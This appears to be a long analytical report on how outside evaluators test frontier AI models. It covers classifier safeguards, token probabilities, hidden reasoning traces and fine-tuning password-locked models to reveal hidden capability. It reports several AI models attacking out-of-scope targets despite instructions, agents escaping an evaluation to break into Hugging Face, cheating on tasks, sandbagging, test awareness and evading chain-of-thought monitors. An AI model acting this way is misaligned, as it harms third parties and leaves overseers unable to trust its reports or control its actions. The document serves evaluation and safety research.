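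The team used a language model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns. They studied more closely the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early tests, and used the other ninety to measure behaviour more broadly. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of scenarios, never did. All three rates may be too low, because models sometimes ran out of budget partway through an attack.

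In the ten most provocative scenarios, GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs. Clarifying the instructions with a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49 runs.

These rates mostly measure inclination, but they also depend on ability, since a model that tries to attack and gets stuck early doesn't count as completing an attack. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour if the classifiers had been on. A customer running the same scenarios through the public API might then have seen a long series of blocks labelled "cyber". The customer couldn't have told from that label whether the filter had stopped the model doing its assigned task or attacking a third party, because the permitted exercise was itself a cyberattack.

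The main weakness of the study is that GPT-6 Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave that as a reason for going ahead. It raised such doubts more often than the two older models, which may account for part of the gap between them. The problem also affected an earlier version of the test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Souly and colleagues remain concerned because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. In one case it dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters. Its stated doubts may have been an excuse, and the study can't establish how it would behave outside a simulation.

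Testing without safeguards has its own dangers. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI had also given the agents live internet access, which OpenAI says was meant to better match the conditions of a human attacker. AISI continued to test without classifiers after this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), its study of the incident, had the classifiers off for every model but used simulated scenarios, and Zero Energy ran with no internet connection. A company has a reasonable case for hesitating to give unfiltered models to a university group that lacks comparable facilities.

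### Whether the unprotected model is the right thing to measure

Most people who try to misuse a frontier model will use the public product with its safeguards on. If the model would succeed at 60% of attempts but a filter blocks 90% of them, it is no more useful to these people than an unfiltered model that succeeds at 6%. AISI names safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between its Zero Energy result and a real attack. On this view, testing through the public API measures the relevant risk, and testing with the safeguards off overstates it.

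There is evidence that the barriers are getting stronger. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, grew from minutes to several hours between model generations. OpenAI also says that Astra is substantially more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Testing the product is the right way to find out how much help an ordinary account provides today.

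But the two models with the same 6% score are equivalent only while the filter holds. If it fails, the first model's success rate rises to 60% and the second's stays at 6%. Charnock and colleagues warn about developers who publish only their results with safeguards on, because this makes a system look less dangerous than it may prove to be once someone finds a jailbreak.

According to the same government report, every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems. Safeguards can also mislead expert testers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that OpenAI's protections made them useless to an attacker. After further work, the Center's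 team got past those protections about half the time. An academic who follows the terms of service and stops at the first warning tests the safeguards much less aggressively.

A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers, which are separate software on the company's servers. OpenAI evidently takes theft seriously, since its new restrictions on Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of the model.

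Companies also use their models internally, sometimes long before release. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No customer was involved, and testing a public product could not have measured that risk. Internal models have some protection. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring all of the model's agent work, including during training and evaluation. It said its monitors read the model's reasoning and trigger a review that can interrupt high-risk activity. However, OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

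## Missing token probabilities and sampling controls

Even when a request gets past every safeguard, the API normally returns only the sampled tokens, without their probabilities. If the model has a 37% chance of answering a question correctly, the customer sees a single right or wrong answer and has to repeat the question many times to estimate that probability.

### From scores to tokens

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token i as

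P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the first token's probability to 87%, and at a temperature of zero the model would always pick that token.

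A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at a temperature of 1. A probability of 67% becomes −0.4, and one in a million becomes −13.8. APIs that offer log-probabilities usually return them only for the k most likely tokens at each position. Chauvin and colleagues found limits on k between 5 and 20.

Some APIs also let customers set top-p, logit bias and a seed. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Logit bias adds a number the customer chooses to a token's logit, which makes that token more or less likely. A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, so the same request should produce the same answer, though Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes this only as a "best effort". According to Chauvin and colleagues, even the probabilities can vary between identical requests, because other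 customers' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic and successive requests may run on different hardware.

### What the companies return

GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities and, according to OpenAI's changelog, doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p either. The restriction is tied to reasoning, the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove these settings from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Researchers can therefore get probabilities only from OpenAI's less capable GPT-6 models, and only with reasoning switched off, which is a poor way to test the limits of what a model can do.

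Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them for Gemini 3 models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on the company's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. The next year, a customer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now produced an error. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Researchers partway through a study that relied on log-probabilities from these models had to change the measure or the model.

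Google also deprecated temperature and top-p in July 2026. Its Japanese-language guide for app developers, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, lists both as unsupported on the latest general-use Gemini models, along with candidate count, which let customers request several answers to one prompt.

Anthropic removed its sampling controls in stages. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts neither, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers. OpenRouter reports the same restriction for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, may have different settings.

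Any company can host an open-weight model and decide what its API returns. EmpirioLabs' *Gemma 4 26B-A4B API* lets customers set temperature and top-p on one of Google's smaller open models, and EmpirioLabs lists log-probabilities among its features. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, including some serving Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

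| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature and top-p | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | no | no | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | only with reasoning off | only with reasoning off | OpenAI, undated |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | unconfirmed | ignored | OpenRouter, undated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | unconfirmed (Gemini 3 models return none) | unsupported on the latest general-use models | Google, 21 July and 13 October 2026; Google and J_Kvt, undated |
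| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, hosted by EmpirioLabs | yes | temperature 0 to 2, top-p 0 to 1 | EmpirioLabs, undated |

Some models accept a request but ignore a setting in it. In a blog post on Google's migration guide, Schmalbach warns that an old request to Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.5 Flash-Lite can stay valid while the controls in it stop working. OpenRouter describes the same behaviour for requests it passes to Sonnet 5. A researcher who reuses an old script could therefore report results "at temperature 0" from a model that never applied the setting.

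### What probabilities add to a test score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a mean score into two parts. He treats the n questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions an evaluator could have asked. Some of the uncertainty comes from which questions ended up in the test, and the rest comes from the randomness of the model's answers:

variance of the mean score = (variance between questions + average sampling noise within a question) / n

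If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the evaluator scores one answer as 1 or 0, the sampling noise on that question has a variance of p(1 − p). In Miller's example, p varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so its average is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3. Then

variance between questions = 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12

average noise within a question = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

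total = 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4

With 100 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is √(1/4 ÷ 100), or 5.0 percentage points. Now suppose the questions are multiple choice and the model replies with a single letter. An evaluator who can see the log-probabilities can record p itself as the score. That removes the noise within questions and leaves a standard error of √(1/12 ÷ 100), or 2.9 points. Without probabilities, the evaluator would need 300 questions to do as well with one answer each. Asking the same 100 questions repeatedly also helps, but with diminishing returns:

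| What the evaluator records for each question | Variance per question | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| Average of 2 answers | 1/6 | 4.1 points |
| Average of 4 answers | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
| Average of 10 answers | 1/10 | 3.2 points |
| The probability itself | 1/12 | 2.9 points |

The gain from reading token probabilities depends on how difficult the questions are for the model. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, there is no sampling noise to remove. But on a hard test where its chance of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 10% across questions, for a mean score of 5%, sampling noise makes up 98% of the variance. Reading the probabilities then cuts the standard error with 100 questions from 2.2 points to 0.3. Models approaching a dangerous capability may well produce scores like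 these.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for using token probabilities, although it also stops the answers from varying. On a true-or-false test with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model at zero temperature always gives the more probable answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error returns to 5.0 points. The mean score can also shift, for example from 67% at a temperature of 1 to 75% at zero if p is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Evaluators therefore lose little precision when a company removes the temperature setting, but they can no longer reproduce older studies that used it or test how a model behaves at other temperatures.

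### Rare outputs

Token probabilities save the most work when the evaluator is looking for something the model almost never writes. If the API returns the probability of a one-in-a-million token, the evaluator can read it from a single request. Without that number, the evaluator needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the token at least once, by the same calculation that gave the 3/n bound. At the standard prices in OpenAI's changelog for GPT-6.1 Sol, three million requests with 200 tokens of input and 200 of output would cost $7,200. Estimating the probability to within about 10% would take around 100 million samples and cost $240,000 per prompt.

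An API that returns only the top 20 tokens will rarely include a very unlikely one. It still provides an upper bound on that token's probability, because a missing token can't be more probable than the last one listed. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.01%, one request shows that every unlisted token is at or below 0.01%. Establishing that bound for a single token by sampling would take about 30,000 attempts in which the token never appeared.

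A harmful answer can also be rare without containing any rare tokens. The probability of an exact text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the text before it. Fifty tokens with a probability of 76% each have a joint probability of about one in a million. To calculate this for a text that the model didn't write, the evaluator needs an API that scores supplied text. In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", the setting that repeats the prompt in the output (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Someone who runs an open-weight model can still score a text, and *Add scores output from TGI*, a forum discussion of Hugging Face's server software, describes how to switch this on. The score covers only one wording, so it understates the overall chance that the model will provide the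 harmful information.

### Models that reason before they answer

These savings largely disappear when a model reasons first. The probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning trace that the model happened to write. To get its overall chance of answering correctly, an evaluator would have to average over all possible traces:

p = Σ_r P(trace r) × P(correct answer | trace r)

Suppose a model finds the right approach in 60% of its traces. After a good trace it gives the correct letter a probability of 99%, and after a bad one 2%. Its overall success rate is about 60%, but a single request would return either 99% or 2%. Recording that probability instead of whether the answer was right would remove only about 6% of the sampling noise on the question, because nearly all the noise comes from differences between traces.

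The evaluator still has to sample repeatedly, which Miller recommends for any test that uses a chain of thought. Probabilities for the reasoning tokens wouldn't remove this need, even if companies showed customers the full reasoning, because there are far too many possible traces to add up. Agent tasks are harder still, since each command depends on the results of earlier ones.

The lack of token probabilities makes little difference in evaluations like AISI's simulated network attacks. It matters more for multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge that the model answers without reasoning, for measuring rare outputs, and for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Access to the probabilities would also give evaluators a cheap way to detect that a company has changed a model.

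### Why companies withhold them

The companies' worry about trade secrets has some basis. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used API outputs to recover the output layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The output layer is the set of weights that converts the model's internal state into logits. The attack also revealed that the hidden dimension, the number of values in that internal state, is 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. A larger hidden dimension often means a larger model, and companies tend to keep the size of their models secret. The team also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

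OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues extracted only a small part of each model. They saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. They also left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation, in which a competitor trains a model to imitate answers that any customer can buy. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used log-probabilities to recover the prompt behind an answer, another leak that would worry a company with a confidential system prompt.

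Fear of extraction explains the present restrictions only in part, if at all. Google introduced log-probabilities more than a year after Carlini and colleagues published their attack, and OpenAI still allows them on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which gives no reason. OpenAI may want to protect its models' reasoning, or it may have decided that too few customers need the feature.

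### Probabilities for researchers only

A company could give these outputs to researchers while withholding them from ordinary customers. Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API through which trusted researchers could see logits and choose or modify the sampling algorithm. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards for such access, including accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what each evaluator needs.

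To run a multiple-choice test, an evaluator needs only the probabilities of the four or five answer letters, not logit bias. Carlini and colleagues report that their attack is ten times cheaper when the attacker has both log-probabilities and logit bias, so withholding logit bias alone would help. They also suggest adding noise to the logits, which they tried only in preliminary experiments. An evaluator could tolerate some noise, since a 10% error in a one-in-a-million estimate rarely matters, but it is less clear how much would stop an attacker.

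The risk of giving token probabilities to a small number of identified researchers seems manageable, and the case for doing so is good when they study rare outputs or models that answer directly. A university group testing a reasoning model on long cyber tasks should probably ask first for the classifiers to be switched off, because it would learn much more about what the model can do from that than from token probabilities.

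## Hidden reasoning traces

An evaluator would usually learn more from a model's reasoning than from its token probabilities, but companies withhold the reasoning too. A reasoning model uses its trace, also called a chain of thought, to break the problem down, try approaches and drop those that fail. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay for these tokens as output, even when they can't read them.

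### What customers get instead

The public APIs return a summary of the trace, an encrypted copy, or just a count of the tokens.

| Model | Returned by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models, June 2026 | number of reasoning tokens | summary (on some models), encrypted trace |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, November 2026 | encrypted trace | summary |
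| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with thinking switched on | summary, encrypted trace | nothing further |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, October 2025 | full trace | nothing further |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | full trace | nothing further |

Customers can use the encrypted copy of the reasoning only by sending it back with the next request, so that the model can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a separate model writes the summaries, and no setting returns the raw trace. If a customer asks a recent Claude model to write out its reasoning in the answer, the API may refuse under the category "reasoning_extraction". In October 2025, Anthropic still invited customers who needed full traces from Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

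Even reasoning summaries can be missing from API responses. A reply in the forum discussion *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described this as expected behaviour for OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, particularly when a request includes tools. Dangerous-capability tests of agents nearly always include tools. The reply also said that OpenAI had improved its summaries for GPT-5 models.

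### Telling inability from a refusal or a fault

An agent that fails a task may lack the skill, may have decided not to help, or may have had a broken tool. Evaluators can use the reasoning trace to tell these cases apart, as Charnock and colleagues point out for refusals and apparent underperformance. If the model works out an exploit in its trace and then decides to withhold it, the failure is a refusal. If the trace shows that the server never replied, the test needs checking.

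Faults in the test can noticeably lower a result. In November 2025, METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools the agent lacked. Excluding the seven raised the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had reasoning traces for only a small sample of its runs, so evaluators can evidently find many such faults by reading the agent's commands and outputs.

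A summary may leave out the detail that explains a failure. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing remark about a timeout may not count as one. A summary might also show that the model considered a safety policy, but not whether it had already found the answer.

Evaluators can catch some faults without seeing the reasoning trace if their scripts check for them. On OpenAI's API, a model can use up its token limit while reasoning and return no visible answer. The response then has the status "incomplete", but a script that doesn't check the status would record it as a failure. On Anthropic's API, switching thinking on or off partway through a turn that uses tools disables thinking for that request without returning an error, so evaluators have to notice that the thinking block is missing.

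### Finding deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability, can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the ability, but its reasoning trace may contain the plan. The best available comparison of raw and summarised traces is from work on the related problem of catching agents that secretly carry out a second task. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), raw traces raised the average share of GPT-5 agents caught from 52% to 80%, while summaries raised the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 72% to 78%. The two models' runs aren't directly comparable, and Claude was easier to catch without traces, so summarising may account for only part of the smaller gain.

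A model's decision to fail on purpose might take up one sentence in a trace of tens of thousands of tokens, and a summariser could easily drop it. A summariser would probably also replace odd language with ordinary English. Evaluators watch for odd language because it could make the reasoning harder to follow. METR found such language in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's traces, including "code illusions" where the model was considering a possibly invalid solution.

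### Finding evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem for tests of what a model is inclined to do, because the model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5's reasoning model in more than 180 environments designed to provoke deception. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. Apollo, which had limited access to the raw reasoning, found that the model often considered what a typical evaluation looks like or what the grader wanted. Such reasoning was less common in runs where the model acted covertly. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspected a test. An outsider with only the outputs would have seen deception fall by about half and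 might have reported a straightforward improvement.

Measured rates of test awareness vary considerably between models. In tests of whether models would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. The rates for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. However, the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet when researchers asked the models to distinguish these tests from ordinary use. A model can therefore mention testing less often without being worse at recognising it.

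The rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. Apollo used an o3-based grader with both a broad and a strict definition. Applying either definition consistently requires the model's actual words, because a summary may omit a brief aside about being tested. An API customer can still ask a model whether a transcript looks like a test, but this measures its ability to recognise tests rather than how often it thinks about them unprompted. Researchers with white-box access can alter the model's activations to reduce its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

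### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how raw traces can support a conclusion about capability. Over three weeks in 2025, METR assessed whether the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI gave METR reasoning traces for some of the tests and answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist".

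METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The estimate was in line with the trend and far below what METR thought the dangerous activities in question would require. It would be unreliable if GPT-5 had been sandbagging, so METR used o4-mini to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR also read some traces by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one trace it correctly identified its task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, but in others it named the wrong evaluation or organisation.

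A reasoning trace with no signs of misbehavior is reassuring only if the model hasn't learned during training to leave those signs out. METR couldn't observe the training, so it asked OpenAI for statements about it.

| What OpenAI stated | What this would rule out, if true |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Low scores caused by training |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | Clean traces from a model that such training had taught to hide its intentions |
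| The measured capabilities fitted the trend from increased training compute | An unexpected jump that the tests had missed |
| It knew of no techniques or tools that would drastically improve performance | Low scores caused by weak elicitation |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | A known conflict with OpenAI's internal findings |

METR concluded that all three dangers were unlikely, and would remain so after further progress no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. It acknowledged that its tests had no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined them. METR thought a model could have done this undetected only with an unlikely leap in ability or a sudden loss of faithfulness in the traces, and it relied partly on OpenAI's statements to dismiss that possibility. It also noted that a finding of serious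 risk would have come too late for the best protection, since OpenAI could already use the model internally and thieves could already have stolen its weights.

A university group could have run similar software tasks through the public API after release and obtained a similar time horizon, but it could not have checked the raw traces for sandbagging or expected OpenAI to answer questions about the training.

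### Later evaluations with raw traces

METR repeated the approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Its monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, and all seven were false alarms. Only 31 of the transcripts came from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and the rest came from scenarios about misconduct and subversion. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If real sandbagging were equally easy to catch and occurred in 12% of RE-Bench runs, the monitor would still have had about a 5% chance of catching none in those 31 transcripts. METR described its evidence as weak and said it had assumed OpenAI's statements were true without verifying them.

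OpenAI's interface for viewing raw reasoning traces did not let METR opt out of data retention. To avoid exposing its private tasks, METR used only main tasks that were already public when it needed visible reasoning in its work on catching secret tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, again with access to raw traces. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Evaluators may learn from a trace that a model cheated, but not whether it could have solved the task honestly.

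METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why companies hide the traces

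OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says users see only summaries "for safety", and Anthropic says summarising prevents misuse. A model may write out dangerous details while working on a request and then leave them out of its answer, so showing customers the trace would reveal what the model had withheld.

Companies also have a commercial reason to hide reasoning traces, which would give a competitor copying a model through distillation the intermediate steps as well as the answers. OpenAI publishes raw traces from gpt-oss but doesn't offer them for its hosted models, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

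A better argument for hiding traces is that it makes them more useful to safety researchers. If customers could read the raw text, a company would be under pressure to train the model to keep it polite and free of embarrassing remarks. The model might then learn to conceal bad intentions rather than abandon them. If the company shows customers summaries instead, it can clean those up without changing the original traces. METR says it is more confident that OpenAI would notice serious misalignment partly because OpenAI chose not to train against Sol's chain of thought.

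These are good reasons not to give raw traces to every customer, but much weaker reasons to refuse a vetted evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has repeatedly given METR access on those terms.

### What a trace can leave out

A trace is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and monitorable if someone reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. An unfaithful trace can still be monitorable. METR gave models questions that they could answer only by using a clue, then tested whether an automated monitor could tell that they had used it. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this. The result offers less reassurance about clues that a model can use without writing anything down.

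Sandbagging on a multiple-choice test may take little reasoning, since a model that knows the right answer only has to choose a different one. Secretly sabotaging a long software project would probably take planning. Reasoning traces are therefore likely to be better at revealing elaborate deception than simple underperformance.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, had more control over its chain of thought, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag undetected and sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks too. The system card called the overall change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. By contrast, OpenAI had found that GPT-5 had little ability to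 control its chain of thought.

OpenAI adds that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge can be such a task, so even an evaluator with Astra's raw traces should put limited weight on finding no sign of sandbagging in the traces from such a test.

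Future models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times and so do more computation between written tokens. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

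METR found Sol's visible misconduct partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show much less misconduct, since those models might simply have learned to evade detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, even with raw traces, because ruling it out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

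## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

An evaluator who can train a model can look for hidden ability without reading its traces. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on a few correct solutions to a task, then tests it again on new examples. If the score jumps, the model probably had the skill already.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that has learned to answer badly in some situations will keep doing so until someone finds a wording that avoids the behavior. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights to make the correct solutions in the training data more probable, and the evaluator doesn't need to know why they were improbable.

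Under the informal definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking for a translation in the style of a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the skill. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

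### Unlocking a skill or teaching one

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill the model already had or teach it a new one, so a higher score afterwards could mean either. Evaluators usually distinguish the two by how many training examples the model needed. Three worked problems can't teach much organic chemistry, but they can make a model that already knows the subject more likely to answer properly.

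Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. They record the model's loss on each example before training on it, which in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Then they subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ_i (loss on example i before training on it − test loss of the finished model)

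Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much generalisable information the model absorbed from the data. Suppose a model starts by guessing on questions with four options, for a loss of 2 bits each, and training on 100 examples raises the probability it gives the correct answer to 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. If all the improvement comes right after the first example, the EDL is about 1.8 bits, which suggests that the model already had the skill. If the loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, the EDL is about 92 bits, which suggests that the model learned the skill from the data.

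Real cases are harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent skill and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and that both scores can rise with more data. A model may also improve sharply at the start of training because it has learned the answer format. The type of training does not settle whether the skill was already present. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, may only amplify what it could already do.

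Whether fine-tuning unlocks a latent skill or teaches a new one matters for risk, because unlocking takes less data and effort, so people with few resources may be able to do it.

### Password-locked models

To test whether training reveals hidden skills, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training capable ones to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was an ordinary sentence placed at both ends of the prompt. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, presumably so that the model would learn the exact sentence rather than react to any odd phrase.

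The researchers could measure each model's hidden capability by supplying the password. They then tried to recover the same performance without the password, starting with supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations that recovered most of the achievable gain | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | a few, often one | close to full |
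| Mathematics problems | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | a few, often one | close to full |
| Explaining faults in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | a few, often one | well short of full |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | a few hundred | close to full |

MMLU probably needed more examples because a single answer letter gives the model much less information than a full worked solution. The shortfall on code faults seems to come from the demonstrations, since that model recovered nearly all of the lost performance when the researchers trained it on explanations from the strong version it had originally learned to copy.

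Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics usually restored performance in the other areas too, even when each had its own password. An evaluator might therefore hope to unlock a model's dangerous skills by training it on harmless problems instead of dangerous demonstrations.

Some of the gain occurred because the locks were fragile. Training on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught nothing useful, slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, though much less than training on good demonstrations did.

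### Where recovery failed

Poor demonstrations limited how well the locked models could perform, and adding more didn't remove that limit. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

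An evaluator without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a correct answer, so the team also tried reinforcement learning. In expert iteration, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and the team trained it on the best 64 each time. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and the team tried it both in a single round and in repeated rounds. They also filtered the weak model's answers and trained on the best ones. They abandoned proximal policy optimisation after struggling to get it to work.

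Expert iteration and repeated preference optimisation recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults. Both did badly on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solved a problem, because the training could reinforce correct answers only after the model had produced some by luck. A model that solved one problem in 10,000 would produce about three correct answers in the 32,000 attempts of expert iteration. First training the model on a few mediocre demonstrations helped considerably.

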